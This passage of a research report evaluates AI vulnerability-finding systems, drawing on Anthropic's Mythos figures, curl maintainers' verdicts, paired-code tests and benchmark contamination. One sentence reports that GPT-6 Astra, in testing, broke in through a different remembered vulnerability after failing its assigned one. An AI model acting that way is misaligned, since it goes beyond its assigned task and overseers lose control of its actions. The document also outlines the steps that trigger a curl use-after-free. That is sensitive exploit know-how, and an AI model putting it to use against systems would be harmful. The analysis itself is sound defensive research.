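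The firms had also examined only about 17% of the candidates, and these were not a random sample, because Anthropic gives priority to those that look most serious. The effect is visible in Claude's severity ratings. In May 2026 Claude rated 27% of all candidates high or critical, but the share was 77% among the 1,868 findings whose ratings the November dashboard compares with the firms' ratings. There is no good basis for applying the 94% to all 37,966 candidates, which would give about 35,800 real bugs, because the unreviewed candidates are different and their precision could be lower or higher.

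*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, raised this objection when Anthropic had published much less. It argued that a rate of agreement on selected successes can't show how many false alarms the model produced before the selection. The later figures partly answer the objection, since they cover more than 6,000 reviewed findings, far more than a few selected successes. The false alarm rate among the remaining findings is still unknown.

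The 94% also does not apply to most of the reports that maintainers received. Of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported, it sent 3,225 (63%) directly to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unreviewed findings. Anthropic warns that these direct reports may contain false positives. More than 4,000 findings that the firms had judged valid had not gone out through the reviewed route, which Anthropic attributes partly to limited capacity. The November totals no longer include many reported findings that Anthropic discovered were duplicates of its other findings.

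The 629 patches are about 12% of the reported findings. This is a conservative minimum for the share of reports worth acting on, because a maintainer may agree with a report but not yet have had time to fix the code.

Writing for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's records in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. About five months into the project, the public ledger of individual findings listed 202 as fixed and 247 as withdrawn or duplicate, which Garrity took as a reason to doubt the true positive rate, then 91.4%. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when the bug was already known, or when somebody edits the details and the finding gets a new entry. Garrity's stronger point is that the records were inconsistent, with the dashboard counting 421 patched findings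 when the ledger listed 202.

### Two scans of curl

curl's maintainers have published their own verdicts on two sets of Anthropic findings, which makes it possible to see what happens to a "valid" report when it reaches the people responsible for the code.

The Mythos report of May 2026 covered 178,000 lines of curl code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one, with low severity, and judged another to be just a bug. The other three were documented shortcomings. Stenberg notes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that "confirmed" meant only that the AI was confident. The model was much more reliable when it reported problems as ordinary bugs. The same report listed about twenty of these, and hardly any were false alarms.

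At the end of October, curl joined OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic repeatedly scans important open-source projects. The first results arrived on 5 November, in an email that announced 45 security vulnerabilities. Each had its own written report and a way to reproduce the problem, and many came with a suggested repair. The maintainers reached these verdicts:

| curl's verdict | Findings |
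|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Just a bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The incorrect report claimed that correct code in curl was vulnerable, and the fix it recommended would have introduced that vulnerability.

Of the 45 findings, 41 named a real problem, and five of those were vulnerabilities. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but "way too eager" to call their findings vulnerabilities. Of the findings, 80% were just bugs, nearly double the average of about 43% for vulnerability reports that curl had received earlier in the year. In Stenberg's experience, AI systems are still bad at judging whether a bug is a vulnerability, though so are human reporters.

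Many recent reports to curl describe unexpected behaviour caused by a strange sequence of calls or combination of options that real programs are unlikely to use. Others describe a failure that would occur every time, so any programmer who wrote such code would notice it at once. The behaviour may well be wrong, and a reproducer will show it, but it is hard to name a user it would harm.

The count is low partly because curl had begun to raise its standard for a low-severity vulnerability. It now dismisses far-fetched cases that it might once have accepted, so a year earlier it might have counted more than five vulnerabilities in the same 45 reports. Curl can't raise the standard without limit, because if it wrongly refuses to assign a CVE number, the decision can be appealed and another organisation can assign one.

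### Why 94%, 91% and 11% are compatible

Most of the apparent contradiction between the outside firms' 94% and curl's 11% disappears when both groups answer the same question. Otherwise, people can quote the first figure to argue that AI findings are nearly all real, or the second to argue that they are nearly all noise.

The firms count bugs that lie outside a project's defences, so their standard is close to a test of whether the bug is real. By that standard, curl's maintainers accepted 41 of the scanner's 45 findings, or 91%. If they had agreed with the scanner as often as the firms agree with Claude, they would have accepted about 42. The 11% figure uses a stricter standard, counting only bugs that an outsider could use to do harm, as judged by curl's current rules.

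The two groups of findings also differ in severity. Claude had rated most of the findings in the firms' comparison high or critical, whereas OSS-Scanner rated 44 of curl's 45 findings low and one medium. The dashboard's findings are therefore more likely than curl's to be vulnerabilities by a maintainer's standard. The firms' earlier reviews support this. By May 2026, they and Anthropic had assessed 1,752 findings that Claude rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% valid and agreed that 62.4% were high or critical.

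curl's May scan fits less neatly. Only two of its five "confirmed" vulnerabilities described a real problem at all, which is 40%, although five findings are too few to estimate a rate. The case does reveal one way in which an outside reviewer and a maintainer could disagree even about the first verdict. A reviewer who reproduces the behaviour may call it a bug without knowing that the documentation warns programmers about it.

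Claude and the firms also disagreed about severity. On the November dashboard, their ratings matched exactly 88% of the time. Where they differed, the firms lowered Claude's rating 169 times and raised it 56 times, and they accepted only 170 of the 302 findings that Claude had called critical. The 88% probably overstates the agreement, because it covers only findings that Anthropic had reported or planned to report. Serious findings are reported first, so those that a firm had downgraded were less likely to be included.

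Maintainers lower the ratings further. Of the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, according to Garrity. Anthropic attributes the gap to projects applying their own rules, which Claude doesn't have when it assesses a flaw. That is reasonable, but those rules describe how people use the software and what its developers promise to protect, so a checker without them lacks some of what it needs to judge whether a flaw matters.

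The first premise of the argument about low-effort checking holds up fairly well, since most of the flaws these systems report after their own filtering are real bugs. Deciding whether a bug is a vulnerability still relies heavily on people who know the project.

### Telling flawed code from repaired code

These rates cover only the flaws a system reported, so they don't show how it would classify code that someone else selected. Researchers test this by giving a model two versions of a function, one with a known vulnerability and one with it repaired. The versions may differ by a single line, such as the missing comparison of n with 16. A model passes only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the repaired one.

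Ding and colleagues introduced the paired test in PrimeVul, a collection of functions from real projects. In 2024, GPT-4, reasoning step by step, got 12.9% of the pairs right. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested newer models on pairs from six collections, the largest set containing 1,000 pairs. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, got between 6% and 25% right, depending on the model and the collection.

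| Model | Both right | Flagged both | Cleared both | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% |

Flipping a coin for each function would get 25% of the pairs right and 25% exactly backwards. Most of these models get less than 25% right, but that doesn't show they do worse than chance, because they may also get fewer backwards. A checker that flags each function with probability p, without looking at it, gets p(1 − p) of the pairs right and the same share backwards, so subtracting the backwards share from the right share removes the effect of guessing. By this measure, Opus 4.8 scores 15.8 points and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scores 9.5, although Qwen had the higher raw score. Opus gave both versions the same answer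 in four pairs out of five, but when its answers differed, they were the right way round about 90% of the time.

Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the text both versions share determines the verdict. A function that handles memory in a risky-looking way gets flagged with or without the added check. Conventional scores such as F1, which combines precision and recall, hide this problem. A checker that flags every function in a balanced set has an F1 of 0.67, and GPT-5.2, which flagged nearly every function, had the best F1 on five of the six collections.

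The low scores are poor evidence about what a model can do with a whole code base and a sanitizer, because the test is hard for reasons that have little to do with a model's skill. Some functions are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them, and nobody can tell that from the function alone. Many labels in such collections are wrong because researchers often infer that a function was vulnerable if somebody changed it while repairing a vulnerability. The models couldn't run any code, and nobody has measured how well human experts would do on the same pairs.

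Missing information is only part of the explanation. Cichoń and Dmitruk also trained a simple classifier on the numbers that open models compute internally while processing the code. For pairs of nearly equal length, it typically ranked the flawed version as more suspicious 78% of the time. The written verdicts of the six models they compared scored 50% to 57% on the full set of pairs. Some of the signal in the internal numbers did not reach the written verdicts. However, the classifier may have learned little more than what an added check looks like, because it did barely better than chance when the repair had removed code.

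Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a system of several AI agents that did much better, getting 64% of the PrimeVul pairs right. It first writes down what the code is supposed to do, then judges the code against that description.

Another worry with old examples is that a model may have seen the repair during training. Lu and Lagaisse (2025), in *From Lab to Reality*, avoided this by collecting 200 vulnerabilities in Linux and the Chromium browser that became public after the models' release. They checked each one by hand and extracted 263 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code. Most of the systems they tested, including four open language models, could not reliably tell the two versions apart.

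Anthropic presented a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD as a leading example of what Mythos could find. The flaw is another unchecked copy, in which the system puts a login credential of up to 400 bytes into a space with fewer than 100 bytes free. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, the founder of a company called AISLE that sells its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities, gave the flawed function to eight small or inexpensive models. All eight found the overflow, and Fort used the result to argue that Mythos was less exceptional than Anthropic's announcement suggested.

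A reader then gave one of the models the repaired function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated the test with seven models, which correctly called the repaired code safe in six of 19 runs. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all three of its runs, and three other models were wrong in all of theirs. The models usually noticed the new length check but argued that an attacker could get past it with a negative length. In FreeBSD that length is an unsigned number, so it can't be negative. Even if it were signed, the comparison would convert −1 to about 4.3 billion, and the check would reject it.

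Finding the flaw was easier in this test than in real work, because Fort had isolated the function and told the models where its data came from. With that much help, a model that tends to call code dangerous will find every real flaw. The same tendency appears in other tests. *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes a system that caught all 132 flaws in a set of artificial programs but had a false alarm rate of 90% for one type of arithmetic error. In one repaired function, a new line rejected any size above a maximum, but the system still flagged the arithmetic that the line protected. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), leading general-purpose models wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of harmless samples. The paper argues for a specialised model, which wrongly flagged 9.7%.

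These results are compatible with the 94% and the 91% because the systems that produce good reports try to trigger each suspected flaw, which removes most false alarms. If Fort's models had been able to run the repaired FreeBSD function on a 400-byte credential, the test would have shown that the function rejects it. Stronger models released since these tests may do better on the pairs. But so far, a model's unaided verdict that a function is vulnerable or safe has been much weaker evidence than a finding with a working demonstration.

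A demonstration can only confirm a real flaw that a model has reported. When a model wrongly calls code safe, there is no input to run and nothing prompts anyone to look again. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied how easily models make this error. They gave models functions from PrimeVul with notes from a static analyser, some of which were false. For the chat server, a false assurance would be a note that the code compares n with 16 when it doesn't, and a false alarm would be a note that the repaired version lacks the comparison.

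False alarms never significantly reduced the models' accuracy, because a model told that a check is missing looks for it and finds it. But false assurances lowered the share of real vulnerabilities detected by 11 percentage points for one DeepSeek model, and by 13 to 19 points for four of the seven models that Liu and Gao tested later. The models could read the code well enough. In a preliminary experiment, a model made 337 statements about the structure of short programs, all correct. In the vulnerability reviews, its mistakes were mostly omissions and poor judgement, and it sometimes abandoned a correct conclusion because a note contradicted it.

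Adding a warning to the prompt did not reliably help the models. Checking each note against the code in a separate step, then showing the model which notes were false, worked better. On 300 new pairs, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when it was given false assurances. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been due to chance.

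## Whether better results mean better checkers or more searching

The second premise of the argument for cheap checking is that AI systems report more flaws because they have become better checkers. A more capable model would raise the count, but so would better software around the same model, more computing per target, more people searching, code that nobody had searched before, or a lower threshold for reporting.

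The order of searches also affects how many flaws each checker finds. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, and one checker finds 40, which the maintainers fix. A second checker then finds 30 of the remaining 60. The second checker found fewer flaws, but it found half of those the first had missed.

Most headline figures reflect several of these causes at once. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partner organisations had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, and that several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The partners had a new model, but they also had free computing and a reason to search their most important software all at once.

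### Two jumps and what changed

In two other comparisons, almost everything that could raise the count changed between the before and after figures, although having both figures makes these comparisons look more like measurements.

| Possible cause | Firefox: 22, then 271 | AI Cyber Challenge: 37%, then 86% |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6, then an early Mythos Preview | Models of 2024, then models of 2025 |
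| Surrounding software | Anthropic's, then Mozilla's new pipeline | A further year of development |
| Computing | Two weeks of scanning, then an unpublished amount | Larger budgets in the final |
| People | Anthropic's researchers, then Mozilla's engineers | 42 teams, then seven finalists |
| Code | The same browser, two versions later | Different challenges |
| Reporting threshold | Mozilla rated severity both times | Different contest rules |

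The figure of 22 comes from a scan by Anthropic's own researchers. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Opus 4.6 started with the browser's JavaScript engine, went through nearly 6,000 C++ files and produced 112 reports, 22 of which described vulnerabilities. Firefox 148 included the fixes. Firefox 150 then fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found.

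Between the two scans, Mozilla built its own pipeline on top of its fuzzing systems. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes many agents working in parallel, each searching one file and writing tests to check suspected bugs. The rest of the pipeline removes duplicates and tracks each bug until the fix ships. Mozilla credits its success to better models and better techniques, without estimating how much each contributed. The pipeline had already found many previously unknown vulnerabilities with Opus 4.6, the model that had found the earlier 22.

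Mozilla's figures for April 2026 come closest to isolating the model's effect. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. These included 271 that Mozilla found with Mythos Preview and fixed in one release, 41 that outsiders reported, and 111 others that Mozilla found. About a third of the 111 came from Mythos Preview but were fixed in other releases, a third came from other models in the same pipeline, and a third came from methods such as fuzzing. The pipeline therefore found roughly 308 of the bugs with Mythos Preview and 37 with other models. This suggests that the model made a large difference, but Mozilla doesn't say how long each model ran or which files it searched, and Mythos Preview may have had most of the machines.

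A looser threshold probably explains little of the rise. Mozilla rated 14 of the 22 vulnerabilities and 180 of the 271 as high-severity, so the number of serious ones increased about 13-fold, while the total increased about 12-fold. CVE counts would misleadingly show a fall from 22 to three, because each of the 22 had its own CVE, but Mozilla groups bugs that it finds internally and put the 271 into three entries.

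The two rounds of the AI Cyber Challenge have even less in common. DARPA reports both success rates in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* and presents the rise as evidence of how far the technology had advanced since August 2024. But the semifinal set a different task. According to *Direction for Detection* (2024), the organisers planted flaws in the change history of projects such as the Linux kernel and the web server nginx, and systems had to identify the change that introduced each flaw. The systems also had restricted computing power.

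For the final, the organisers switched to projects in the format of OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. Zhang and colleagues explain that they did so because adapting systems to each project had taken too much engineering in the semifinal. Finalists also got three unscored practice rounds. Three AI companies each gave every finalist $50,000 for models, whereas DARPA lists $5,000 in model credits per team for the semifinal.

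The final's challenges may also have been easier than the semifinal's. In a later test by Zhang and colleagues, ordinary fuzzers without a language model found 54% of the final's planted flaws, while the AI systems had found 37% of the semifinal's. The fuzzers had the advantage of preselected harnesses, but it is still hard to credit the whole rise from 37% to 86% to better AI. The finalists' systems and the challenges are becoming open source, so somebody could rerun the systems with 2024 models and measure how many of the flaws they still find.

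### The sceptics' evidence

After the May 2026 scan of curl, Stenberg wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing" and that he saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier tools. Over the previous eight to ten months, AI analysers from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, including fixes for probably a dozen or more CVEs. Mythos added one CVE and about twenty ordinary bugs.

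Stenberg acknowledges that the earlier tools had more and easier bugs to find. The scan was also a limited test of the model. Its report describes agents reading files and then confirming each suspicion by rereading the source, whereas Mozilla's pipeline wrote and ran tests. Stenberg's evidence is good reason to doubt that Mythos was a big improvement for a project that had already used several AI tools, but it can't show how the tools would have compared on the same code if none of them had checked it before.

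In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI treated the ability to find flaws separately from the ability to exploit them. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test building attacks, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a wide 90% interval of three to 13 months.

One of Anthropic's own tests gives similar evidence. The company gave its models five attempts to turn each of 50 crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into a working attack. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice and Mythos Preview 181 times in 250 attempts. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* notes that the crashes had already been found, that the test removed the sandbox that normally confines a web page's code, and that nobody outside Anthropic had replicated it.

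Epoch AI found the evidence on discovery much less clear. At 21 notable organisations, high- and critical-severity CVEs were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in computing credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if people had spent as much on them. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery probably lies in fewer false alarms (higher precision) and better judgement of severity. It does not determine how many more flaws the model finds on a fixed budget.

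However, Epoch AI infers too much from the single May scan of curl. One run in one simple setup can't establish that earlier tools had already found everything Mythos Preview could have found there, and curl's maintainers accepted a dozen more vulnerabilities from AISLE alone that summer.

### "System over model"

Fort, AISLE's founder, concludes from curl that a specialised system can beat a leading laboratory's even if the laboratory has the better model. The company calls this "System over Model". According to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026), Stenberg posted on 24 August that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then ran its own system and sent 29 reports. Within days, the maintainers had accepted six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity.

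The article is partly an advertisement for the system that AISLE sells. But Stenberg had published the zeros before AISLE's search, and curl's maintainers made the decisions, which both strengthen the evidence. The "six to zero" score is less fair than it looks, because the zero covers only what Mythos could still find after the maintainers had dealt with its earlier reports. The order was reversed in November, when Anthropic's scanner found five vulnerabilities in curl after AISLE had searched it. Whoever searches second gets credit for what the first searcher missed but can't find what was already reported. Fort also doesn't name the models inside AISLE's system or say how much computing it used.

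Experiments that hold the model fixed support part of Fort's argument. In *SWE-Test*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave agents the source code of a real program and asked for an input that would make it take a particular path. For a chat server, the task might be to reach the code that handles group messages. The agents could check how close each attempt had come, and all had the same 24-hour limit. The model Kimi-K2.6 solved 35% of the tasks when it ran in Claude Code, 17% in its developer's own agent software and 4% in a generic alternative called Terminus 2.

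The reverse experiment holds the system fixed and changes the model. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, had AI agents search 12 components of Windows in compiled form, without source code. Each agent could write three million output tokens per component, tokens being the short pieces of text that a model produces. A finding counted only if it crashed a fresh copy of Windows and did not duplicate the same model's earlier findings. Five of the models worked through OpenAI's agent software, Codex, with the same tools:

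| Model | Distinct flaws found |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 116 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 |
| GLM 5.3 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 |

OpenAI's low-cost model, Luna, came last, so any advantage Codex gives OpenAI's models can't be the main explanation. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.7, which also used their own makers' software, found 56 and 25 flaws respectively.

The tools also mattered. In a test with a smaller budget, GPT-6 Sol found 67% fewer flaws when Kim and colleagues removed the server that translates compiled code into a more readable form. "System over model" is therefore only partly right. A poor system can limit what a good model finds, but with good tools and equal budgets, the choice of model still made a more than tenfold difference.

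Across the experiment's 84 searches, the number of functions an agent inspected had almost no correlation with the number of flaws it found (−0.04). Kim and colleagues also examined 110 findings of previously unknown flaws. In 77 cases, another model had inspected the same function by the same point in its budget but never reported a valid flaw there. The models had often looked in the right place without recognizing the flaw or managing to demonstrate it.

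A larger token budget helped some models far more than others. GPT-6 Sol found 51 flaws with its first million tokens per component, 22 with the second and 43 with the third. Grok found 18, then 6, then 1. It submitted 12 reports with the second million tokens and 12 with the third, so most of these extra reports were bad.

### Successive models under equal conditions

Kim and colleagues compared rival models. Whether checkers are improving over time is a question about successive models, and several benchmarks provide such comparisons.

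CyberGym contains 1,507 old vulnerabilities. The model gets a description of each and must write an input that triggers it. *Section 3*, an online summary of a chapter in Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, gives scores for several Claude models. Anthropic also regularly runs its models on about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz and grades the worst crash they can cause. Epoch AI quotes some of the results. FrontierCyber uses real software and hardware without planted flaws, though a model can sometimes succeed by exploiting a known vulnerability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports FrontierCyber scores for two OpenAI models.

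| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Opus 4.6: 67% | Mythos Preview: 83% |
| Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, any crash | Opus 4.8: 61.5% | Mythos 5: 80% |
| SWE-Test | GLM-5.1: 23.3% | GLM-5.2: 41.7% |
| SWE-Test | Qwen3.7-Max: 30% | Qwen3.8-Max: 55% |
| SWE-Test | Kimi-K2.6: 35% | Kimi-K3: 35% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | GPT-5.6 Sol: 14% | GPT-6 Astra: 63% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | GPT-5.6 Sol: 17% | GPT-6 Astra: 39% |

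The later model did better in every row but one, and Kimi-K3 also improved from 8% to 25% when the agents got no feedback on their attempts. Anthropic has since reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests, including the OSS-Fuzz test.

CyberGym is the weakest of these tests as evidence about discovery, because the model gets a description of what to look for. It is also nearly saturated. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber reached 85.6%, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster*, and Anthropic has dropped the benchmark from its reports as too easy. Scores also depend on the exact setup. Epoch AI uses a revised score of 74% for Opus 4.6, which would cut Mythos Preview's lead from 16 points to nine unless Mythos Preview's score also needs revising.

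Even in a careful comparison, gains from more computation can look like gains in capability. Shi and colleagues ran each model at its default reasoning effort, and GLM-5.1 solved 14 of their 60 tasks while GLM-5.2 solved 25. When they set GLM-5.1 to high effort, it solved 23, so letting the old model reason longer produced most of the apparent gain from the new one. Shi and colleagues did not test GLM-5.2 at high effort, where it might have pulled ahead again.

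Both older and newer models miss flaws. In *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1*, Sheng, Kezic and colleagues (2026) built 77 challenges from published bug reports and counted any distinct crash, including ones the reports didn't mention. Out of 579 points, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 58, Sonnet 4.6 scored 156 and Opus 4.8 scored 196. These models differ in size as well as age, so the scores don't cleanly measure progress. None of the three triggered a crash in 13 of the challenges, all of which contained a confirmed flaw.

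### Answers in the training data

As with the paired tests of vulnerable and repaired code, models' training data may include the answers to a benchmark of old flaws. Newer models' data usually run to a later date and so may include more of the answers, making progress look faster than it is.

Anthropic's researchers ran into this problem with Firefox. Opus 4.6 reproduced a high share of the browser's old CVEs, but Ben Asher and colleagues did not know how far to trust the result, so they had it search the current version for new flaws instead. OpenAI has similarly warned about ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes one task in which Astra failed to exploit the assigned vulnerability, then broke in using a different one from memory.

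OpenAI then built a new version of the test from vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's cutoff. The security vendor Penligent has reproduced the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol got 78.5% on the public test and 11.5% on the new version, while Astra got 100% and 39%. The scores may have dropped partly because the models remembered answers to the public test, and the new vulnerabilities may also be harder. But Astra's lead grew from 21.5 points to 27.5, so remembering old answers can't explain all of its improvement.

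Research on ordinary bugs has found the same effect. *BenchChecker* (2026) reports that closed models repaired significantly fewer bugs once the researchers removed examples that were probably in the training data. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) cites a study in which models had to name the faulty file from a bug's description alone. Their accuracy reached 76% on a famous benchmark and 53% on other projects. Testing only on recent flaws helps, but some training data now run to June 2026, leaving only a few months of material.

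### A clean test

A clean test would run successive models from one company on the same version of a program, using the same agent software. Each model would start from an untouched copy, so that earlier models' findings don't reduce what is left to find. A second round could give each model the agent software that suits it best, since software tuned for the old model may hold back the new one.

A fair comparison gives every model the same budget, but budgets that are equal in tokens can differ in money. Kim and colleagues gave every model the same number of output tokens, and GPT-6 Sol's searches cost $4,318 while Opus 5's cost $9,788. A test should report money and time as well as tokens, and should count the flaws found at several points, because a model that leads early may later stop finding new ones. A larger budget doesn't always help. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) gave models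 extra budget to find errors in the rules of web applications, but only eight attempts succeeded, and five of those had finished within the original limits of 20 minutes and $5.

The same people should judge every report by one standard, without knowing which model wrote it. Kim and colleagues used GPT-6 Sol to judge the reports, including its own, though every crash also had to recur on a fresh machine and people corrected ten of the 334 verdicts. Refusals should be counted separately. GPT-6 Astra refused all 20 of its tasks in the extra-budget experiment, which reflects its maker's safety policy and doesn't measure its skill.

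Finally, the flaws need to have been unknown when the newest model was trained. Kim and colleagues compared the dates of Microsoft's repairs with each model's training cutoff or release date. At most 27 of the 248 findings could have come from a repair that the model had seen. They also tried the crashing inputs on a version of Windows released nine months later, and 146 distinct flaws from all their experiments were still there.

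Their experiment already meets most of these conditions, but it lacks an older model from the same company, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and repeated searches by every model. With those additions, it could measure progress between a company's models by the cost of finding flaws. The existing results already allow that comparison between rivals. GPT-6 Sol found its first 51 flaws for about $1,500, while finding 56 with Opus 5 cost more than six times as much.

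## What follows when a scan finds nothing

The third premise of the argument for cheap checking is that a system that is good at finding flaws can also show that code has few of them. For a scan that finds nothing to show this, the system's recall must be high enough that few flaws would be missed. This is hard to test for most software, because nobody searches it again straight away. curl is an exception, because many people searched it with many tools in 2026. Searches that found little or nothing were soon followed by others that found a lot.

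### The curl record

Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, a weekly email to curl's followers, reported that the team had worked through 809 suspected problems from two AI analysers, ZeroPath and AISLE. About 15% led to fixes. Stenberg believed that most of the easy fixes were done and that there was now "a diminishing return". By November 2026, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year.

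The table lists both searches and releases, so some vulnerabilities appear twice, once when somebody found them and again when curl published them.

| Date | Event | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before May 2026 | AI tools lead to 200 to 300 fixes in eight to ten months | Probably a dozen or more |
| 6 May | Mythos scan | 1 |
| Early June | Trail of Bits reviews the code for a week | 1 |
| 24 June | curl 8.21.0 | 18 published |
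| July | curl accepts no vulnerability reports | |
| 24 August | Mythos and Codex Security have nothing more to report | 0 |
| 24 to 27 August | AISLE sends reports | 6 accepted within days |
| 2 September | curl 8.22.0 | 10 published |
| 15 September | An Anthropic researcher reports a flaw | 1, severity high |
| 14 October | curl 8.23.0 | 24 published |
| 24 October | About ten new reports arrive each day | 13 awaiting publication |
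| 5 November | Anthropic's OSS-Scanner sends its first results | 5 |

The June release set a record for the project. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026* notes that one of the 18 flaws had been in curl since March 2001, making it the oldest anyone had reported. Shortly before, a Trail of Bits engineer had spent a week reviewing the code in a collaboration with OpenAI. According to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, that review produced 22 issues, one of them a vulnerability. A project that had commissioned only that review, or only the Mythos scan, could have concluded that its code was nearly free of vulnerabilities.

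AISLE (2026) suggests that Stenberg's post about the single Mythos finding prompted the wave of searches that followed. That may be partly true, but reports from other researchers were already arriving while he was drafting the post.

In August, the wave of reports to curl seemed to be ending. The team had feared a flood when it began accepting reports again after its month off, but Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026* records seven in the first week, one of them a vulnerability. The team confirmed no vulnerabilities the following week. On 24 August, Stenberg posted that Mythos and Codex Security had found nothing. A day later he posted a new score, "Mythos: 0 Aisle: 29", which Fort quotes.

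Fort sells the system that won this comparison, but curl's own records support the account. Stenberg's post mentioned three vulnerabilities awaiting publication, as did Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] August 14, 2026*. Curl's advisory *CVE-2026-80230* (2026) credits Fort with one of the six accepted flaws and dates the report to 24 August. In *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026*, Stenberg described a long queue of further reports, most of them from AISLE. Three of the six accepted reports date from 24 August itself, so AISLE's search either took only hours or began before Stenberg's post. The timing doesn't matter for judging recall, because the flaws were in the code either way.

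AISLE later credited a single audit of curl with 24 CVEs. The curl project published 18 of them on 14 October, and the other six are presumably the ones from August.

The most serious flaw of the year also came after the empty lists. Luna Tong of Anthropic reported it on 15 September, using the company's new OSS-Scanner. curl had published only two flaws with a high rating since 2021, and Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, explained that the team brought its next release forward because of this one. The flaw is a use-after-free, in which a program goes on using a piece of memory that it has already given back. Triggering it takes several steps in order:

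1. A program uses curl to upload data to a malicious server over HTTP/2, a protocol that carries several transfers on one connection.
2. The server pauses the upload, sends part of a reply and cancels the transfer, but keeps the connection open.
3. curl shuts the transfer down but keeps a pointer to its record.
4. The program frees that record and then tells curl to clean up everything else.
5. During the clean-up, curl downloads more data from the server into the memory where the record used to be, then follows an address that it finds there.

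The server can choose that data so that curl runs the attacker's code. Tong supplied a working demonstration, though Stenberg considers a real attack very difficult and a crash much more likely. The bug is easy to miss when examining one function at a time, because no single line looks wrong. To find it, a reader has to follow one record through the behaviour of the server and the program, and through curl's own shutdown.

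### How old the missed flaws were

A scan's empty result applies only to the version of the program that was scanned. curl's October release contained 476 changes made in 42 days, so a flaw found in October may not have existed in August. Before counting a later discovery as a miss, somebody has to check when the flaw entered the code.

For AISLE's six August flaws, curl's advisories and the Linux distribution Debian's security tracker name the version that introduced each.

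| Flaw | In curl since |
|---|---|
| curl accepts a server with no certificate although the program demanded a particular key | 7.45.0 (2015) |
| A site at co.uk can set a cookie that curl sends to every site under co.uk | 7.46.0 (2015) |
| curl reuses a connection despite a changed setting for trusted certificates (Windows and macOS only) | 7.71.0 (2020) |
| With the wolfSSL library, stored certificates override the program's own choice | 8.9.1 (2024) |
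| A tab character defeats the protection on "secure" cookies | 8.13.0 (2025) |
| With some OpenSSL settings, curl uses memory after freeing it | 8.14.0 (2025) |

The newest of the six flaws, which Debian's *CVE-2026-80229* traces to version 8.14.0, was about a year old when Mythos scanned curl in May, so all six were already in the code. At least eight of the 24 flaws in the October release were there too, because curl lists them among the flaws in version 8.8.0, from May 2024. The oldest of those eight, which leaks a password to a proxy server, dates from 2003. The high-rated flaw is not on the 8.8.0 list, so it appears to be newer than that version and may have entered the code after the May scan.

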